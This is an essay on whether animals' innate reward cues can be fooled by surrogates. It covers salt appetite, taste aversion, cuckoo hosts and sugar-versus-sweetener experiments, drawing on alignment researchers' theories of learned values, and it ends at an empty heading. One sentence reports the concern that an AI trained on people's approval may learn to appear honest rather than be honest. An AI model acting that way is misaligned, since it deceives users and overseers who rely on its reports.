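Rats normally dislike very salty water, but a rat short of sodium drinks it eagerly. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this reversal to test whether a cue's attraction comes from past experience or present need. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

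One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic, which flushes sodium out of the body, and a hormone that imitates the body's signal of sodium shortage. The rats had never been short of sodium before. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third. They didn't taste the salt solution in their new condition until later that day. Several days afterwards, when their sodium had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

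A running record of how pleasant the lever's consequences had been can't explain the change, because they had all been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered what the lever predicted, a salty taste, and that their brains recalculated its value from their current need. In their formula, if we leave out later rewards, the cue's pull is its learned value plus the logarithm of a factor κ that reflects the state of the body. In the ordinary state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and a shortage raises κ to 20, the pull becomes about +1. The factor must be specific to salt, since the sugar lever became no more attractive.

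The result rules out any version of the cue view that gives a cue a fixed value, and it fits a model in which reward depends on need. But the rats changed their behaviour before the lever had any new consequence, so the experiment is not an example of correction. They also had not learned that salt cures a shortage. In an earlier experiment described by Spector, Krieckhaus and Wolf trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water or for various salt solutions, then depleted them of sodium for the first time. The lever now delivered nothing, but rats that had earned sodium pressed it two to three times as often as rats that had earned water or other salts. Spector takes this as evidence of an innate link between the need for sodium and its taste.

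The reversal has limits. Robinson and Berridge mention other experiments in which rats short of sodium did not pursue an action that would bring them salt until they had tasted salt again while still short of sodium. They suggest that the instant change depends on a distinct cue such as their lever. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food known to the researchers that can either punish or reward an animal depending on its needs. But a milder effect is common. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that food becomes more pleasant with hunger, and warmth with cold.

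### Learning from illness

Illness provides better evidence that consequences can reverse a cue's appeal. Rats like saccharin, but they came to dislike it when Garcia and his colleagues paired it with gamma radiation, as *Brain Signaling of Indispensable Amino Acid Deficiency* recounts. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. In rats it differs from most conditioning in four ways, according to *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus*. A single pairing is enough, and the illness can follow the taste by several hours. Rats also learn to avoid a new taste more easily than the taste of their daily food, and they readily connect illness with a food's taste but not with its colour or shape.

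Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, examined how the brain links a flavour to illness that comes later. They gave mice a sweet grape drink and, half an hour later, an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, while mice that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water. In the central amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about harm, 34 per cent of recorded neurons responded to the new flavour. Their activity subsided after the drink, but the later illness reactivated them. The neurons that reacted most strongly to the brain's illness signal also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mice next drank it.

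So sweetness, an innately attractive cue, can lose its appeal because of what follows it. But a typical surrogate does no immediate harm and only fails to provide what the cue signals. Missing energy is a much weaker signal than nausea, and selection would have favoured learning quickly about poison. The mice that kept drinking the familiar flavour also show that a cue can keep its appeal even when illness follows, if earlier encounters with it were safe. Taste aversion therefore shows that animals can correct an innate attraction, but not that a harmless surrogate triggers this correction.

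### How hosts came to reject cuckoos

Animals don't have to learn every check individually, because selection can add a check when a surrogate makes a species lose enough offspring. Cuckoos exploit the cues that make other birds sit on eggs and feed chicks. A young common cuckoo throws the hosts' own eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the hosts then feed the cuckoo alone. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports that there are 276 host species and that a week-old cuckoo can beg as loudly as a whole brood of the hosts' chicks. Reed warblers reject some cuckoo eggs but never a cuckoo chick, which they feed until it fledges. Dunnocks accept even eggs that look nothing like their own.

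Other hosts are harder to deceive. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* reports that azure-winged magpies rejected a foreign egg in 28 of 31 nests. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*, studied what hosts do with foreign eggs outside the nest cup, where Baerends's gulls worked hard to retrieve wooden ones. The hosts retrieved some eggs, ignored some and got rid of others. Species that suffered more from cuckoos were quicker to reject eggs unlike their own and retrieved fewer.

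Superb fairy-wrens in Australia can correct their first response to a cuckoo's egg, whereas birds that reject an egg on sight just have a better first cue. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos easily get past the fairy-wrens' defences during egg-laying. After the eggs hatched, the fairy-wrens abandoned 40 per cent of nests that held a lone Horsfield's chick and every nest that held a lone shining bronze-cuckoo, a species that only occasionally lays in their nests. They never deserted a brood of their own. Fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia are stricter. In *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, 15 cuckoo chicks hatched, and the parents threw out all of them within 24 hours but none of their own young.

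Most hosts may lack such defences because cuckoos are too rare for the defences to be worthwhile, or because too few generations have passed for them to evolve. Selection can break the link between a cue and parental care, but it took many generations to do so. These cases give little reason to expect that an individual will stop responding to a surrogate its ancestors never encountered.

### Whether a check is only another cue

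A defender of the cue view can accept all this and reply that each check is another cue. Nerves respond to molecules, hormones and shapes rather than directly to nourishment, safety or parenthood, so anything that reproduces the same molecules, hormones or shapes will get the same result from the check.

In *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren*, Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues report that the presence of a single chick is one trigger for abandoning a nest, so females sometimes abandon a lone chick of their own. Experienced females make this mistake less often, and all females are more likely to abandon a lone chick when more adult cuckoos are around. These refinements add further cues. Common redstarts, whose cuckoos lay perfectly matching eggs, desert some nests in which a cuckoo has laid but not those in which a researcher has placed a cuckoo egg. They probably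 react to seeing a cuckoo at the nest, according to *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution*.

Learning to avoid a poisoned flavour also depends on a signal inside the body. Zimmerman and colleagues stimulated a group of hindbrain neurons that signal malaise half an hour after mice tasted a new flavour, and the mice learned to avoid it without being poisoned. When the researchers destroyed these neurons, mice poisoned with lithium learned poorly.

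Even the need for salt reaches the brain through signals that can mislead it. In *Behavioral and Physiological Aspects of Sodium Replacement in Sodium Deficient Rats*, Jalowiec (1971) compared rats with similar sodium losses. Those that already had high levels of aldosterone, a hormone the body releases when sodium runs low, drank far more salt than they had lost, while the others replaced the loss exactly. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* reports that shining light on certain genetically altered hindbrain neurons makes mice vigorously lick strong salt solution and even rock salt, and that silencing those neurons cuts a sodium-depleted mouse's salt intake by 75 per cent. Spector adds that the drug amiloride, which blocks the tongue's sodium detector, abolishes the extra licking that sodium shortage causes in rodents, even though the animals still need sodium and it is still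 available.

The reply is right about the mechanism, but accepting it means dropping much of the cue view's original prediction, that a surrogate keeps working as long as it carries the first cue. If later signals can cancel that cue, the surrogate has to imitate them as well, and fewer things can pass with each added check. Bronze-cuckoo chicks evolved to resemble fairy-wren chicks because fairy-wrens rejected those that did not, according to *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010). The University of Cambridge reports that bronze-cuckoo lineages have begun to split into new species, with strikingly different chicks. Yong (2012), in *Fairy wrens teach secret passwords to their unborn chicks*, describes another check, a begging call that fairy-wrens teach their young before they hatch and that a cuckoo chick does not know. A cuckoo that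 passed all these checks would have to be very like a fairy-wren, whereas a wooden egg needs only the right shape and a large enough size.

The two views still predict different results when an early signal and a later one conflict. An experimenter could give two groups of animals the same surrogate equally often, and in one group artificially trigger the later signal each time, much as Zimmerman's group did with malaise. Both groups would get the cue without the state. If they lost interest at the same rate, the cause would probably be habituation, and the reward would be attached to the first cue. If the group with the artificial signal kept responding while the other stopped, the missing signal would explain the other group's loss of interest. A third group could get the real state with the known signal blocked. If these animals also kept responding, the state must be reaching the reward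 system by some other route.

It is harder to tell whether correction erases a cue's innate value or only outweighs it. One test, suggested by Keramati and Gutkin's equations, is to let animals lose interest in a sweetener and then offer it again when they are much hungrier. If the estimate has fallen to zero, the reward is zero at any level of hunger. If the correction is incomplete and the estimate is still 1, the reward is 39 at H = 80 but 99 at H = 50, so the sweetener's appeal should return as the animals get hungrier. If part of the reward is attached to sweetness itself, as the term T implies, some appeal should remain even when the animals are full.

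## The view that innate rewards train learned concepts, which then carry the motivation

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, tastes gain or lose value. People also work for things that have no taste, smell or fixed shape, such as a friendship or a finished thesis, and natural selection can't have prepared a response to each of these. A third view explains this motivation by giving innate rewards a smaller role. Crude cues trigger the rewards, but learning attaches value to whatever concept the person had in mind at the time. That concept then guides what the person seeks.

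Newborns, for example, attend to face-like patterns, and a smiling face is probably rewarding long before a baby understands what a person is. As the child grows, these rewards arrive while they are thinking about particular people. The adult therefore wants friends, and would not give one up for a life-size photograph of a better smile. If this is right, a superstimulus may still attract an adult's attention, but it shows what started their learning rather than what they want now.

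### What genes can refer to

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues for part of this view in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can predict which parts of its network will hold it, so nobody can write code in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees the AI believes exist. Turner thinks the same problem applies to genes and brains. Each brain forms its own concept of death somewhere among its connections, so genes cannot wire fear to it. By the same reasoning, they cannot specify a circuit that reacts when someone thinks about family, suspects a swindle or believes that another person has higher status.

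Genes can, however, use nerve cells in predictable positions. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces, connected to the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Rayo and Robson argued that genes can connect a motive only to something a sense or organ registers. Turner's argument explains why genes can't connect a motive to a learned concept, even though it is in the same brain.

Turner argues against the idea that an innate circuit could connect to the concept of a person because most brains may store it in roughly the same place. People born blind care about other people, yet their brains are organised so differently that such a circuit would connect to the wrong place. Turner puts the chance that genes reach several concepts of this kind at about 3 per cent, down from an earlier 8, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's criticism of ethology in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had treated the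 pecking of chicks as innate, but Lehrman pointed to evidence that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg.

A better reply to Turner is that genes don't need to specify where in the brain a concept is represented. A crude innate detector could pick out the right cells by their activity, since the cells that fire most reliably when it does probably represent what it detects. One commenter on Turner's essay calls this proxy matching and gives imprinting as an example. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, and soon recognises her individually. If a person is there instead, the gosling follows the person. Proxy matching would give genes more influence over concepts than Turner allows. But the concept would still get its value through a cue, and a surrogate present at the right moment could take the mother's place.

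Another commenter suggests that genes specify many goals through signals from inside the body, such as hunger, using control systems older than complex brains. Learning would then start from a signal closer than sweetness to the state being tracked, which brings this view nearer to the correction view.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. This forms a shard that favours similar thoughts in similar situations. The person learns to value the friend's company, although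 the smile supplied the reward.

*The heritability of human values* (2022) criticises shard theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes account for differences between people. Relatives' values resemble each other for genetic reasons, which may seem odd if people learn their values, but genes could affect values by affecting rewards. For example, someone who gets a stronger reward from smiles may become more sociable, even if everyone has to learn what a friend is. One reply to the critique is that the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code to describe, while an adult's likes and desires might take millions or billions.

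### A fixed circuit and a learning one

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, has proposed how the brain might do this. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of Byrnes's online series last revised in January 2026, divides the brain into two parts. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up less than a tenth of the human brain. Its circuits, largely fixed by genes, run reflexes and issue rewards. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and learns from experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this model. It compares the Learning Subsystem to a neural network that could learn almost anything and describes the Steering Subsystem as determining what that network learns.

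The division would explain why the brain processes visual input twice. Mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that this circuit cannot depend on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and it is unpredictable which of its cells, if any, will come to respond to such shapes. The brainstem therefore needs its own detector. But that detector has no access to concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce unless some other process connects them to a signal it can use.

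Learning provides the connection. Suppose someone tries a Swedish princess cake for the first time. The idea of eating it has little value yet. The tongue registers sugar, and the steering circuit issues a reward larger than the learning system predicted. The learning system then raises the value of whatever thought is active, in this case "eating princess cake". The update can take the same form as Duriez and colleagues' rule for tastes:

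V ← V + α(r − V),

where V is the learned value, r the reward and α the fixed fraction. If r is 8 and α is one half, V rises from 0 to 4, then to 6 and 7. The next time the person passes a bakery, the thought of going in for cake has a high value before any sugar has touched the tongue.

### Refusing a drug in advance

Planning relies on the learned value, which the reward corrects only afterwards, so the two can differ. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of the many people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward would rate taking the drug as good, but their learned value rates it as bad and determines what they do.

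They have never taken the drug, so the low value must come from other ideas that the plan brings to mind. Suppose a plan's value is the sum of the values of those ideas. "An exciting evening" adds 3 and "becoming an addict" subtracts 10, because the person already dislikes illness and losing friends. The plan's value is −7, so the person refuses. If they had taken the drug and received a reward of 20, the rule above would have changed the value to

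−7 + ½ × (20 + 7) = 6.5,

and they would have wanted another dose. By refusing, they prevent the reward from ever correcting the value. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), and mentions never having smoked for the same reason.

Some people go further and change what the drug does to them. Byrnes mentions opioid addicts who take naltrexone and alcoholics who take disulfiram, and describes both as editing the reward to match the learned value. That description fits naltrexone better, because naltrexone blocks the receptors that opioids act on. Disulfiram adds a punishment by making a drinker feel ill, much as lithium chloride did to the mice that drank grape juice.

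The example shows that a learned value can oppose the reward for a particular act, but not that it has become independent of reward. Because addiction is miserable, someone who cared only about total lifetime reward would also refuse. Byrnes imagines a harder case, in which a person expects more reward and still refuses. Someone in the middle of a long disarmament project is offered a drug that would leave them blissfully content with the world as it is. They would refuse because they judge the offer by what they want now, which is to prevent nuclear war.

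*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) makes the same point about a substitute. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon would not try to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. These thought experiments show what people would endorse more clearly than what they would do.

### Rewards that respond to beliefs

In the account so far, the reward depends on a cue, and learned concepts take over afterwards. Byrnes's later *Reward Function Design* complicates this by pointing out that people can get a reward merely by thinking. For example, someone might realise that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment, and feel rewarded when only their belief has changed and no cue is present.

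Fear of spiders is a simpler example. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for good reason to believe that one is hidden nearby. If only visible spiders were punishing, a person could close their eyes, feel better and gradually learn that hidden spiders are harmless. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this with learned predictors that come before the reward. In *Big picture of motivation*, such a predictor learns to anticipate a signal by perhaps a fraction of a second. It learns from visible spiders, but the thought of a hidden spider has a lot in common with the thought of a visible one, so the predictor responds to that too and triggers a real punishment.

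These predictors must not learn from every experience, or the absence of a visible spider would teach them to ignore hidden ones. For social rewards, Byrnes suggests that the brain has an innate detector for faces, voices and touch, and a learned detector for people. The learned detector is updated only when the innate one is active but keeps working at other times, so a person can sympathise with a friend in another country without gradually losing the ability to do so.

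Under this proposal, if a face or voice switches the learning on, a convincing surrogate could trigger an immediate reward and also change what the person's brain treats as a person. Byrnes discusses a related mistake, an AI that cares about the welfare of teddy bears, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

The same essay corrects Byrnes's 2025 account of why most people would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens whom nobody will ever meet in exchange for a bubble tea for their spouse. He had explained the refusal partly by saying that the learned detector stops updating when nobody is present. He now thinks that pausing the updates leads by itself to phobias and caution, not kindness, and that it matters more that the reward responds to the belief that the aliens are happy. There is still a dilemma about when learning should stop, because a reaction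 that keeps updating will eventually follow the flaws in its training signal, while one that stops may no longer fit once the person's understanding of the world has changed.

Under this revised account, an innate reward is no longer simply attached to a cue, because a learned concept can both trigger the reward and be reinforced by it. But the evidence for this mechanism is thin. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes the work on social instincts as hypotheses that still need experimental data, especially maps of the brain's connections.

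### What rats learn to want

Experiments with rats give more direct evidence that learned values control behaviour. In work published in 1992, the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. He then made them hungry and let them press again. The lever now delivered nothing, so they could not learn anything new about the food during the test. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed less when full only if they had previously eaten the food while full.

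Balleine and Anthony Dickinson call this incentive learning. They had found a similar effect with illness a year earlier. Rats that fell ill right after pressing a lever for sugar solution pressed no less the next time. They cut back only after tasting the solution again.

So neither hunger nor illness controlled the pressing directly. The rats acted on a stored value for the food, which changed only when they tasted it again. As the learned-concept view describes, an innate reaction trained a value that then motivated action. The rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they needed sodium did not have to taste salt again first, but they were reacting to a cue rather than performing an action they had learned in order to get salt, and the two kinds of behaviour may depend on different processes. Balleine's results also don't establish whether the rats valued the food's flavour or its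 nourishment. If they valued only the flavour, a surrogate with the same flavour would have attracted them just as much.

The second line of research shows that animals can learn different things from the same rewards. In a 2011 study led by Shelly Flagel, a lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into a cup, whatever the rat did. Some rats came to approach and nibble the lever (sign-tracking), while others went to the cup as soon as the lever appeared (goal-tracking). Both groups had learned that the lever predicted food.

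Flagel's team used two lines of rats bred for how actively they explored a new place. One line mostly went to the lever (sign-trackers) and the other to the cup (goal-trackers). During training, the burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, moved from the pellet to the lever in the sign-trackers but not in the goal-trackers. A drug that blocks dopamine's effects prevented the sign-trackers from learning to approach the lever, but the goal-trackers still learned to go to the cup.

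Terry Robinson and Flagel found in 2009 that sign-trackers would learn to poke their noses into a hole just to make the lever appear, and would do so more than goal-trackers. This shows that the cue itself was rewarding, which the gull experiments didn't test. It doesn't follow that the goal-trackers had a concept of food, because the cup is also only a place where food appears, though a more useful one to visit.

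### When the learned value follows the cue

Sign-tracking is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the learned-concept view, which expects value to move from cues to the things they signal. In the sign-tracking rats, value moved from food to the metal lever that signalled it. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams found a similar attraction in pigeons, which kept pecking a lit key that signalled food even though each peck cancelled the delivery.

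In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that many different learned values can fit the same history of rewards. A child whose parents punish lying may come to dislike lying or may come to dislike getting caught, and if the parents catch every lie, the punishments don't distinguish the two. A learner can also credit a reward or punishment to the wrong thing. Someone who is punched by Tessa but mistakes her for her identical twin will afterwards be nervous around the twin.

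Learning may even favour the cue over the state it signals, because the reward responds to the cue, and a learned value that predicts the reward more accurately will follow the cue more closely. While all smiles come from friends, a value attached to friends should predict the reward of a smile well. Once surrogates also produce the reward, a value attached to smiles predicts it better. Byrnes makes a related point about an AI trained on people's approval, for which "coming across as honest" is probably easier to learn than honesty because the impression the AI makes helps to predict people's immediate reactions.

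The learned-concept view therefore predicts that long exposure to a surrogate should gradually teach a person to value the surrogate itself, if it keeps producing the innate reward and nothing corrects it. On the correction view, exposure should instead make the surrogate less attractive, because later checks correct the cue's value. If the learned-concept view is right, people's original values would protect them mainly by keeping them away from the surrogate, as when Byrnes refuses to smoke.

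The other main objection, raised in response to the paper-moon example, is that people often consume things they reject on reflection. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, for example, presumably expects that deciding not to drink will not be enough. The person's considered judgement and the attraction of a drink are both learned, so a learned value can still conflict with that judgement or fail to control what the person does.

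Shard theory can use context to explain why someone who plans to stay sober might still drink. The plan may dominate in a doctor's office, while the sight of a bottle at home may activate a different influence. But this explanation would fit equally well if the person refused the drink. To test it, researchers would have to measure beforehand how strongly each influence operates in each setting, then predict whether the person will drink.

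## Sweeteners: what happens when taste and nutrition come apart

The correction and learned-concept views differ on whether long exposure to a surrogate weakens or strengthens its appeal. Sweeteners are a good test because animals and people consume them repeatedly. Saccharin, sucralose and acesulfame K act on the tongue's sweet receptors, as sugar does, but provide no usable energy. Researchers can also supply sugar without sweetness, by delivering it straight into the gut or by using mice that cannot taste it.

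### Sweetness without sugar

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices between them. They preferred saccharin from the second day, and in the end 94 per cent favoured it. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold did not change their preference. Even rats that had more than tripled their cocaine intake over three weeks of long daily sessions soon came to prefer saccharin.

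Lenoir and colleagues suggest that very sweet drinks are supernormal stimuli, because most mammals' sweet receptors evolved when sugar was scarce. But they compared saccharin with cocaine, not with a natural food such as ripe fruit. Rats also chose sugar water of matching strength over cocaine, so the experiment doesn't show that saccharin is more attractive than sugar. The timing may also have favoured saccharin, because a taste is immediate while cocaine takes several seconds to act. Delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds weakened the rats' preference only slightly, but *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* cites other experiments in which changing the dose, the effort required or the delay moved rats towards the drug.

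How long the preference lasted matters more for the question about drives. The rats kept choosing saccharin through 15 days of testing although it never supplied energy, as the cue view predicts. But even a rat that tracked energy would have had little to detect, because it could drink at most 0.3 millilitres at a turn, or about 3 millilitres a day. Even the 4 per cent sugar water would have supplied only about half a kilocalorie in that volume. The rats also had unlimited chow, and no sugar water was offered alongside the saccharin for comparison.

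Well-fed rats worked for saccharin, which suggests that part of the reward from sweetness does not depend on bodily need. The extra term that Keramati and Gutkin added to their model for very rich foods likewise does not depend on need.

### Sugar without sweetness

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need in order to pass on a sweet taste. These mice came to prefer sugar solutions anyway. When they drank sugar, their brains released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region that usually responds to tasty food. Scientific American describes the control experiment, in which the researchers replaced sugar with sucralose. Normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the sweet-blind mice did not.

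*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a similar result. Sweet-blind mice received sugar on one side of the cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups later showed preferences of 70 and 79 per cent for the side where the sugar had been. In a third group, the researchers had destroyed certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger, and these mice showed no preference.

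A sweet-blind mouse has no innate attraction to the taste of sugar, so it must learn from what happens after it drinks. It can learn to like something as arbitrary as one side of a cage. The correction view predicts this learning. If innate reward depended only on sweetness, the mice should have formed no preference.

de Araujo and colleagues concluded that the mice were responding to calories. But table sugar, or sucrose, breaks down in the gut into glucose and fructose, and both supply energy. The experiment could not establish whether the mice had learned from the energy or from one of the molecules that carried it.

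### Sugar against sweetener

The experiments described so far did not match sugar and sweetener for attractiveness. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice a bottle of glucose and a bottle of acesulfame K, at concentrations that mice find equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates. Their preference changed markedly within a day, and by 48 hours they drank almost only the glucose. Mice without working sweet receptors also switched to glucose.

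To find the signal responsible, Tan and colleagues looked for brain cells that became active after mice drank sugar but not after they drank sweetener or water. They found them in the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, a brainstem area that receives signals from the internal organs. Sugar delivered directly to the stomach activated the same area. In recordings, these cells responded strongly to glucose passed through the intestine, but cutting the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, eliminated the response.

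The team then watched individual sensory neurons of the vagus nerve. About 200 of them responded to a minute of glucose in the intestine, and fewer than 1 per cent of those also responded to acesulfame K. Their response to glucose depends on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose from the intestine into the cells of its lining, and a drug that blocks SGLT1 severely reduced it. Galactose, another sugar that SGLT1 carries, activated the same neurons, while fructose, which it does not carry, activated very few of them.

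Finally, Tan and colleagues used a toxin to silence the brainstem cells that sugar activates. The six treated mice still preferred glucose and acesulfame K to water, but they never came to prefer glucose to acesulfame K. Mice therefore need the gut signal to learn to prefer sugar, but not to be attracted to sweetness.

Normal mice could switch to glucose without losing interest in the sweetener. Suppose sweetness has a value of 10 to a mouse, water has a value of 0, and the gut's glucose signal adds 5 to the value of whatever came before it. Glucose then rises from 10 to 15 while the sweetener stays at 10, so the mouse switches to glucose although the sweetener is as attractive as ever. On the correction view, the sweetener's own value should fall from 10 towards 0 when no glucose signal follows the sweetness. A choice between two sweet bottles shows only which one the mouse values more,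 so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

A better test would be to give mice nothing sweet except a sweetener for several weeks and then let them choose between it and water. Tan and colleagues compared sweetener with water in the silenced mice, but on the first day of testing, before the mice had much chance to learn that no sugar followed. The persistence of Lenoir's rats suggests that sugar gains value rather than that the sweetener loses it, but the evidence is weak because the rats drank only small amounts.

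Another of Tan's experiments made a sugar-free drink act like sugar. Mice chose between cherry and grape drinks, both sweetened with acesulfame K. One was much less sweet and made up only 18 per cent of what they drank. The researchers had altered the mice's sugar-responsive brainstem cells so that the drug clozapine would activate them, and they then added clozapine to the less sweet drink. After 48 hours its share had risen to 61 per cent, while in unaltered mice it barely moved, from 19 to 21 per cent. The sweeter drink still made up 39 per cent of what the altered mice drank, so sweetness influenced their choice even when the gut signal favoured the other drink, although Tan and colleagues call the change a complete switch.

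### How quickly the gut signal works

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the signal to its origin in neuropod cells, which are scattered through the lining of the small intestine and connect directly to the vagus nerve. Sugar makes these cells release glutamate, a chemical messenger between nerve cells. Sucralose acts through a different receptor and messenger, ATP, and activates a separate set of vagal neurons.

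To test whether these cells affect choice, the researchers built a flexible optical fibre that could survive inside a moving gut and implanted it in mice. They let the mice drink sucrose and sucralose until they had a stable preference for sucrose, then silenced the cells with light, on and off, for an hour. During that hour, the eight mice took 58.9 per cent of their drink from the sucrose bottle, compared with 90.8 per cent for ordinary littermates under the same light. The treated mice drank as much as usual in total, and their preference returned once the silencing stopped. Blocking glutamate in the intestines of four normal mice also reduced their preference for sucrose, from 82.4 to 44.0 per cent. Activating the neuropod cells whenever mice drank sucralose made them drink more of it.

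The speed of the loss is surprising if learned value controls choice. Tan's mice needed about a day to acquire their preference. Once a mouse has learned to value the taste of sucrose, an hour without the gut signal should change little, just as Balleine's rats kept pressing for a food until they had tasted it again. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that the mice still preferred sugar but could no longer tell which drink it was. If so, animals use the gut signal both to learn what to value and, within seconds of a drink, to help identify what they have swallowed.

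Sweeteners such as sucralose excite the vagus nerve, but mice offered both a sweetener drink and a sugar drink learn to choose the sugar. So a signal from the gut is not a reward just because it reaches the brain, which fits the earlier distinction between triggering a response and rewarding an animal.

### A molecule or its energy

Tan and colleagues found that the gut check is not a test for food. They used methyl-α-D-glucopyranoside (MDG), a modified form of glucose that SGLT1 carries into the cells of the intestine but that the body can't break down for energy. Five mice offered MDG and acesulfame K came to prefer MDG, much as other mice had come to prefer glucose.

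Fructose contains as much energy as glucose, but the glucose transporter SGLT1 does not carry it. According to *Ingestive Classics*, from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour when researchers paired it with stomach infusions of a calorie-free glucose analogue, but not when they paired it with infusions of fructose.

| Substance | Carried by SGLT1 | Usable energy | What mice do |
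|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Come to prefer it to a sweetener |
| MDG | Yes | No | Come to prefer it to a sweetener |
| Fructose | No | Yes | Do not learn to prefer a flavour paired with it |
| Acesulfame K or sucralose | No | No | Prefer it to water, but not to glucose or sucrose |

This pattern is hard to fit with either the cue view or the correction view. A reward attached only to sweetness can't explain why mice abandon one sweet drink for another. But the gut check that makes them switch responds to a molecule, so a substitute can trigger it. MDG activates the gut sensor SGLT1 without providing usable energy, much as saccharin activates sweet taste receptors on the tongue. The reply that every check is only another cue is therefore true of SGLT1.

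A glucose sensor would have responded to nearly all the sources of sugar a wild mouse ate, because fruit and other natural sources usually contain glucose along with fructose. If the sensor rarely failed, there would have been little selection for a more direct measure of energy.

However, there seems to be a further check. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, compared glucose with MDG directly. Mice licked at two flavoured drinks, and their licks triggered small infusions into the stomach, glucose for one flavour and MDG for the other. Before training, the six mice took 43 per cent of their licks at the flavour to be paired with glucose. After four sessions with each flavour, they took 92 per cent, even though the test included no infusions. With weaker solutions, the share rose only from 41 to 67 per cent. When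 the researchers swapped the pairings, the mice gradually reversed their preference, taking 78 per cent of their licks at the new glucose flavour after six more sessions.

If SGLT1 alone accounted for the reward, the two flavours should have ended up about equally preferred. Zhang and colleagues also infused each substance into the vein that carries blood from the intestine to the liver, and found that glucose raised dopamine in the striatum but MDG did not. Surgery that routed food past the first part of the intestine left the preference for glucose intact, at 82 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strongest reward comes from the body's use of glucose after it has passed through the gut wall.

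Discomfort might explain some of the difference. MDG visibly upset the animals' stomachs at concentrations of 20 per cent or more, and it could have done so mildly at 12 per cent. Mice infused similar amounts of both substances during training at 12 per cent, which counts against this explanation. In rats, though, MDG made a flavour less attractive instead of more, so it evidently has effects besides imitating glucose.

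The mouse experiments suggest that sweetness registers first, the SGLT1 signal follows within seconds, and a signal that depends on using the glucose comes later. Saccharin tastes sweet but doesn't trigger the SGLT1 signal, while MDG triggers that signal but apparently not the later one. Each stage is harder to trigger falsely than the one before, but even the last may not measure energy as such. *Fructose and glucose trigger different brain responses* (2026), a research summary from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that these two sugars affect hunger-controlling cells and food preferences in mice differently, although they provide equal energy.

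### Sweetness and calories in people

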